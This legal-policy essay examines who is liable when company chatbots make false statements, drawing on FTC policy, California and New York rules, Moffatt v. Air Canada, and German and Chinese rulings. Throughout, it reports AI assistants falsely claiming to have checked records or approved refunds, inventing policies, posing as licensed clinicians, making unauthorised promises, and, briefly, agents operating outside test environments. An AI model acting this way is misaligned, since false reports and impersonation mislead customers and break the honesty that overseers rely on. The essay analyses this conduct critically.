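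The FTC's proposal doesn't deal with access to records, but some of its reasoning could apply. It refers to "explicit and implicit representations" about what AI systems are suitable for. *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that this extends deception from what a company claims about a product to how it designs the model. If steering a model away from what users expect can be deceptive, launching an account assistant that generates reports of checks it can't make may also be deceptive.

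That would be a considerable stretch. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026) notes that all but one of the proposal's examples are hypothetical. The real one concerns misleading claims that a conversational AI tool could replace humans, which matches the FTC's 2025 complaint against Air AI. The 1983 test was enough for that ordinary marketing case, and it would be enough for the bank as well.

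In September 2026 Ferguson said that existing law should be tried before anyone writes new rules for AI agents. Days later, reports confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, which evaluates AI models, over agents that had operated outside their test environments. That inquiry is mainly about security, but Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story" is also relevant to false claims of access. Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised a task and what permissions the agent had. In the bank's case, a log with no tool call would prove that the reply was false.

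### Laws on professional titles

General rules on deception can apply when a patient is misled into believing that a chatbot is a licensed nurse. Many places also have stricter laws that reserve professional titles for people with a licence. These laws don't require proof that the title affected a patient's decision.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 489 has applied the state's laws on healthcare titles to AI. Companies that develop or deploy an AI system may not use a term, letter or phrase in its advertising or functionality that implies it has a healthcare licence. The system also may not imply that a licensed person is providing its advice or assessments. Each use counts as a separate violation, and the board that licenses the profession can take action.

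The word "functionality" extends AB 489 to what the chatbot generates as well as what the company advertises. A chatbot's statement "As your nurse, I'd recommend rest" could be a violation even if the company's website never mentions nurses. The company in the bank example could dispute whose claim the generated sentence was, but AB 489 leaves much less room for that argument.

The law covers only healthcare, so a chatbot posing as a financial planner would fall under other rules. It also depends on the words a chatbot uses, so it wouldn't stop a health chatbot from gaining credibility through an expert's style, as the financial advice in Kapadia and colleagues' experiment did. A ban on sounding knowledgeable would be unworkable and prohibit a lot of accurate health information.

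A 2025 Nevada law goes further by prohibiting companies from representing that an AI system can provide professional mental or behavioural healthcare. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000.

The main enforcement case of 2026, Pennsylvania's suit over Emilie, the supposed psychiatrist on Character.AI, accuses the company of practising medicine unlawfully under an older law rather than a new AI law. Such laws are well established, but they were written with people in mind, so a court may have to decide whether software, or the company that runs it, can practise medicine at all. AB 489 avoids this question by making the company responsible for the words used.

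The fictional setting is the hardest issue. Emilie was a character on a role-play site, and an actor who plays a doctor isn't impersonating one. But Emilie allegedly claimed to be able to assess whether a user needed medication, and an actor doesn't make that claim to the audience. The same reply would have misled someone who came to the site for help but not someone who came for a story.

### New York City's proposed rules

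On 20 October 2026 New York City proposed rules for automated customer service. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that they would cover any company doing business in the city if all or "substantially all" of the communication comes from technology, including old-fashioned phone menus. Companies would have to disclose at the start that the customer is dealing with a machine, and failing to do so would be a deceptive trade practice. Samuel Levine, the city's consumer commissioner, previously ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau and was there when it brought the DoNotPay case.

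The rules would also cover some false answers. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, explains that it would be deceptive to promise customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably give people irrelevant or erroneous information. "I have checked your account" would be erroneous if the assistant couldn't see accounts. One such reply might not meet that standard, but an assistant that gave it to every worried customer could well do so.

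*Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* (Gold, 2026) describes the proposal as requiring businesses to connect people quickly to a human when a chatbot can't help. In Brinsa's more qualified account of the text, the city would presume a violation if a business offered no way to reach a person, but the business could try to prove otherwise. A simple option such as "Press 0" would be enough. When no one is available or the queue is too long, the business could offer an alternative, such as a callback or an email address.

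The option to speak to a human would help customers who realise that the assistant can't see their records. At a bank, the person who answers can probably look at the account. The option helps less if a customer believes the assistant's false reply, because they think their records have already been checked and have no reason to ask for anyone else.

The penalties are $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. Their effect on a large company would depend on how the city counts violations. A company whose assistant gave 100 false replies would pay $344,575 if the city counted each reply as a violation, but $525 if it counted the faulty assistant as a single violation. The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November. Levine said the start date would depend on how many comments the city received, and that companies would then have a transition period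 to make the changes.

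## Who answers for what a company's assistant says

A fine for deceiving consumers doesn't by itself repay a customer who relied on a false answer. To get money back, the customer usually has to show that somebody is responsible for what the assistant said. Suppose the shop's AI assistant, which has no connection to any orders, replies, "Yes, we have approved your refund." That statement could be attributed to any of the following, or to nobody.

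- The assistant, which generated the words.
- The deployer, in this case the shop, which put the assistant on its website and is presumably the "we" in the sentence.
- The maker, which trained the model to produce fluent and confident answers.
- Nobody, because no person chose the words. The philosophers Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, mention ants that happen to spell out a sentence in the sand. The sentence may even be true, but the ants haven't claimed anything.

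The assistant can't pay compensation because it owns nothing, though it may offer to put things right. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, describe telling Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer had led to a loss of $130. It replied that it was "really sorry" and wanted to "help make things right". They argue that a chatbot can't take responsibility by apologising, because it can't commit itself to behaving differently. They also think designers have an interest in users knowing who or what is responsible for a chatbot's failures.

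### Proxy assertion

In 2013 the philosopher Philip Nickel proposed that a machine could speak on someone else's behalf, a theory known as proxy assertion. Williams and Bayne retell his example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, but he is making the request and is responsible for it. Under this theory, when a shop's AI assistant says "we have approved your refund", the shop is making that statement, whether or not the assistant understands it.

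The father knows that his daughter will ask for flour, whereas the shop did not know that its assistant would announce a refund. Green and Michel, two other philosophers, use the idea of endorsement to avoid this problem. In their example, a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. The department endorses whatever the system issues, so each fine counts as the department's statement.

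Williams and Bayne object that this covers only organisations that have endorsed a system's output in advance. There may be no such organisation when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot about the Romans. They also doubt that "proxy" is the right word. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so it is more than a conduit like someone reading out a script. A spokesperson composes sentences too, but has to understand the employer's position and can get into trouble for misstating it. They prefer to call chatbots "proto-asserters", which, like toddlers, have some of a speaker's abilities to a limited degree. That may describe chatbots better, but it doesn't help a customer decide whom to ask for the money.

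A company that disclaims everything its assistant says is a harder case. Suppose the shop's terms say, "The assistant's answers are not statements by this shop, and we do not endorse any of them." If endorsement is an attitude the shop can decline to have, there is no proxy assertion, and nobody answers for the false "yes". Yet the shop installed the assistant to answer customers' questions, and it saves on staff because customers accept the answers. It would be absurd for the shop to make the same disclaimer about an employee at its returns desk.

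The theory still holds if endorsement depends on what the shop does in public. The disclaimer would then be one piece of evidence, and putting the assistant at the returns desk would usually outweigh it. A warning that answers may be wrong is different, because a shop can endorse answers while admitting that some may be wrong, as weather forecasters do with their forecasts. Alternatively, one could accept that nobody asserted anything and hold the shop responsible for carelessly installing a machine that produces false sentences where customers will rely on them.

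### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on these questions is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot, customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out applications after the trip.

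Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee said anything about applying afterwards. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, applied for the reduction within a week and spent months trying to get it. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay.

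Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements.

| What Moffatt had to prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed a duty of care | It did, as a company providing a service to a consumer |
| Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's answer contradicted the policy page |
| It made the statement negligently | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
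| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | Moffatt had no reason to know which part of the site was right |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, that argument would also have excused it from liability for what its human staff told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that the airline said the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But in the decision, that claim is Rivers's interpretation of an argument the airline never explained. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's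 website and that the airline was responsible for the whole site.

The airline also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the correct policy. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why the policy page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, so the link didn't protect the company.

Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (Two addition errors seem to have reduced the award by $20, since the decision's own figures give $670.88.) The award was meant to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement. In practice, it gave them roughly the discount the chatbot had promised.

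*Moffatt* is better known than its legal weight justifies. Business Law Today acknowledges that it isn't a court decision, so it is at most persuasive authority elsewhere. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem "rather superficially". Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada, which relied on contract terms it did not supply.

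The airline also gave no information about how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, so somebody may well have written the answer in advance. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the ruling as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. If a person wrote the answer, it was easier to attribute to the airline than a sentence a language model generates for one customer.

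### German rulings in 2026

A German court has since dealt with that harder case. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. In April 2025 someone asked the company's chatbot whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered yes, and when asked for their exact title, it gave one that doesn't exist. Neither doctor had completed specialist training, and the company's website had never claimed otherwise.

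Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human decision lay behind its answers. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this on 12 May 2026 because the company had decided to use the chatbot and could limit what it said, even though nobody had chosen the individual answers. After the association complained, Aesthetify had added an instruction and a filter that stopped the false answers, and the court treated the ease of this fix as evidence of control. The court's reasoning comes close to proxy assertion, but it relies largely on control over the system, where the philosophers' version relies on endorsement.

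Aesthetify also said that an outside firm had built the chatbot using only the accurate text on Aesthetify's website. The court held that Aesthetify was responsible for its contractor, and that both should have foreseen that patients would ask such an obvious question. It did not decide whether a company would be responsible for a false answer that a user provoked with a leading question.

Aesthetify's last argument was that people know AI makes mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles. The judges replied that many consumers place particular trust in computers because they think machines make fewer errors than people. This tendency is called the machine heuristic. The experimental evidence for it is mixed, and the judges cited no studies. They also argued, more convincingly, that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot to talk to customers if it had expected them to distrust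 the answers.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Hamm ruling and *Moffatt* as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's website. But the Hamm court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims and pay €260 in costs, and didn't have to decide whether a misled patient could claim damages. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the ruling was not yet final in June and that the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

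On 28 May a regional court, LG München I (2026), ruled similarly on Google's AI Overviews, which had wrongly associated two publishing companies with subscription scams. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and wasn't liable until someone told it of an obvious violation, but the court held that the summaries were Google's own content. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a list of links leads to other people's statements, whereas an overview combines sources into new claims that may appear in none of them. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* adds that, in the court's view, victims of such claims would otherwise have no legal remedy. The order was a preliminary injunction, and MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported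 in June that Google was contesting it.

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. A perfume company had complained that a search engine's AI summaries recommended cheap imitations of its brands. LG Berlin II (2026) found that the operator, whose name is redacted in the published judgment, neither steered the content of the summaries nor made them look like its own commercial communication.

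The Berlin and Munich rulings are partly compatible. The Berlin case was about trade marks, where a company is liable only if it uses the mark in its own marketing. Google could therefore be responsible for a false statement about a publisher without having used a perfume brand's mark that way. The Berlin summaries also reflected what other websites said, while the Munich court objected to claims that the sources didn't contain. But the Berlin court's finding that the operator didn't steer the content is in tension with Hamm, where the power to set limits on the answers was enough. Vetrugno lists Frankfurt and Hamburg rulings from September 2025 alongside Hamm and Munich as evidence that German courts are converging, but doesn't discuss Berlin.

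### A chatbot that promised ¥100,000

In June 2025 a user in China asked an AI app about a university, and the app invented a campus. When the user objected, the app promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for ¥9,999, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*.

The court dismissed the claim in January 2026. According to Sixth Tone, it reasoned that an AI system can't make legally binding promises of its own, and that the developer hadn't authorised this one to make promises for the company. The lawyer Liang writes in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* that neither side appealed, so the judgment is final. Because the court treated the app as a service, the user had to prove fault, and an error alone wasn't enough. Clear warnings and reasonable technical safeguards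 count in a provider's favour.

The Hangzhou and Hamm courts agree that the AI system isn't a legal person. From this, the Hamm court concluded that the chatbot was a tool and its statements were the company's, while the Hangzhou court concluded that the promise bound nobody. The facts explain some of the difference. Aesthetify's chatbot answered questions about Aesthetify, on which customers could expect the company to be right, while the Chinese app answered a question about somebody else's campus. The Hangzhou case also involved a promise to pay, which raises a different legal question from a false statement of fact.

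Other countries have less case law on this question. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, expect South African courts to find *Moffatt* persuasive and to place liability on the company that deployed the chatbot. This is the opinion of three lawyers at one firm, who note that no reported South African case has tested it.

### Apparent authority and Cursor's "Sam"

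The Hangzhou court asked whether the developer had authorised the promise. Common-law countries also recognise apparent authority, under which an agent can bind a firm without permission if the firm's own conduct makes the agent seem authorised. Suppose a shop puts someone in uniform behind the till and privately forbids them to give discounts above 10%. If that person agrees to 20% off, a customer who knew nothing of the limit can normally hold the shop to the price.

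The customer's belief must be reasonable, and it must come from something the company did. An agent can't create authority just by claiming it. An assistant's statement "I am authorised to approve refunds" would therefore count for little by itself. The company's decision to have it handle refund requests would be much stronger evidence. The rule developed for human agents and companies, and courts may prefer to treat software as a tool. The customer's argument is much the same either way, because it depends on how the company presented the assistant.

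Cursor's support bot, Sam, had plenty of apparent authority. The company used it to answer support requests and didn't tell customers that Sam could explain some policies but not others. These arrangements led customers to believe, reasonably, that Sam could state the rule on logins.

It is less clear how apparent authority would help a customer, because it is useful for enforcing a promise, and Sam's invented policy was a restriction that no customer wanted to enforce. If Sam had promised three free months as an apology for the logouts, a customer would have had a good argument for getting them. Somebody who cancelled because of the supposed one-device rule would do better to claim negligent misrepresentation, as in *Moffatt*. They would have to show that the company had been careless and that cancelling had cost them something, such as the unused part of a prepaid year, though a customer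 who found a cheaper tool the next day might have lost nothing.

The Chinese user would probably have lost under this rule too. A ¥100,000 payment for a mistake about a campus doesn't sound like something a company would let its chatbot offer, whereas a 90-day window for claiming a discount sounds like an ordinary airline policy.

### Dividing responsibility between maker and deployer

The courts in these cases did not have to choose between a deployer and the separate company that trained its model. Google had both roles, as OpenAI does in Allan Brooks's lawsuit, and Aesthetify's outside developer wasn't a defendant. Commentators differ on which party they emphasize. Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders see an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want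 to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants courts to hold the makers accountable.

A sensible division would follow who made each decision and who could have known about the problem.

| Question | Usual answer |
|---|---|
| Who chose the assistant's name and put it on the support desk? | Deployer |
| Who wrote the system prompt? | Deployer, or a contractor working for it |
| Who knew which records were connected? | Deployer, or the same contractor |
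| Who trained the model that reports checks it hasn't made? | Maker |
| Who could find out how often it does so? | Maker, through tests; deployer, through tests and its own logs |

For a false claim of access, the first three answers matter most. The maker of a general-purpose model can't know whether a particular shop has connected its orders, so it can't tell whether "I have checked your order" is true there. The shop can tell, so it should answer to the customer for "we have approved your refund", even if the maker's training made that sentence more likely. Likewise, Cursor's company should answer for the policy Sam stated, since only the company knew what its policies were.

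The model's maker bears more responsibility when the deployer couldn't reasonably have discovered the fault. For example, the maker may have advertised that its model reports only actions its tools have completed, or released an update that made false reports more common without warning anyone. The deployer could then try to recover its costs from the maker, depending on their contract. The customer shouldn't have to work out which of them was at fault before getting the money back, particularly as many deployers don't say whose model they use.

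### Would companies withdraw useful assistants?

The usual objection to strict liability is that companies would stop offering assistants if they were liable for false answers even when they had taken reasonable care. According to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*, the Hangzhou court warned that strict liability could hinder innovation.

Making a company pay for its assistant's mistakes could lead it to switch off an assistant that does more good than harm. Suppose an assistant answers 100,000 questions a month and saves the company $1 on each, or $100,000. Of those answers, 500 are wrong in a way that costs the customer $300, a total of $150,000. If the company had to pay for those losses, it would do better to switch the assistant off. But if customers value each instant answer at another $1, a benefit the company ignores because it goes to them, the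 total benefit is $200,000, and switching the assistant off leaves people $50,000 a month worse off overall.

However, the company can keep the assistant for some questions and pass the rest to staff. If all 500 harmful answers concern customers' own accounts, and such questions are a tenth of the total, passing them to staff gives up $10,000 of the company's savings and avoids the $150,000. Strict responsibility gives the company a reason to look for such changes. Without that responsibility, customers bear the $150,000, and the company may never calculate the cost.

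Aesthetify achieved something similar with its instruction and filter, and kept its chatbot. But the filter blocked the German word for a medical specialist altogether, and the company had employed doctors who were specialists, so patients may have lost some true answers as well as false ones.

Existing law is also less strict than the objection implies. The tribunal in *Moffatt* required negligence, and the Hangzhou court required fault. A fault rule is hard on customers, though, because they have to prove what went wrong inside a system that only the company can inspect. In *Moffatt*, when Air Canada produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, Rivers inferred that the evidence wouldn't have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure. As a compromise, a tribunal could treat tool-call records the same way. If a company won't produce the record of a check its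 assistant claimed to have made, the tribunal could infer that the assistant never made it.
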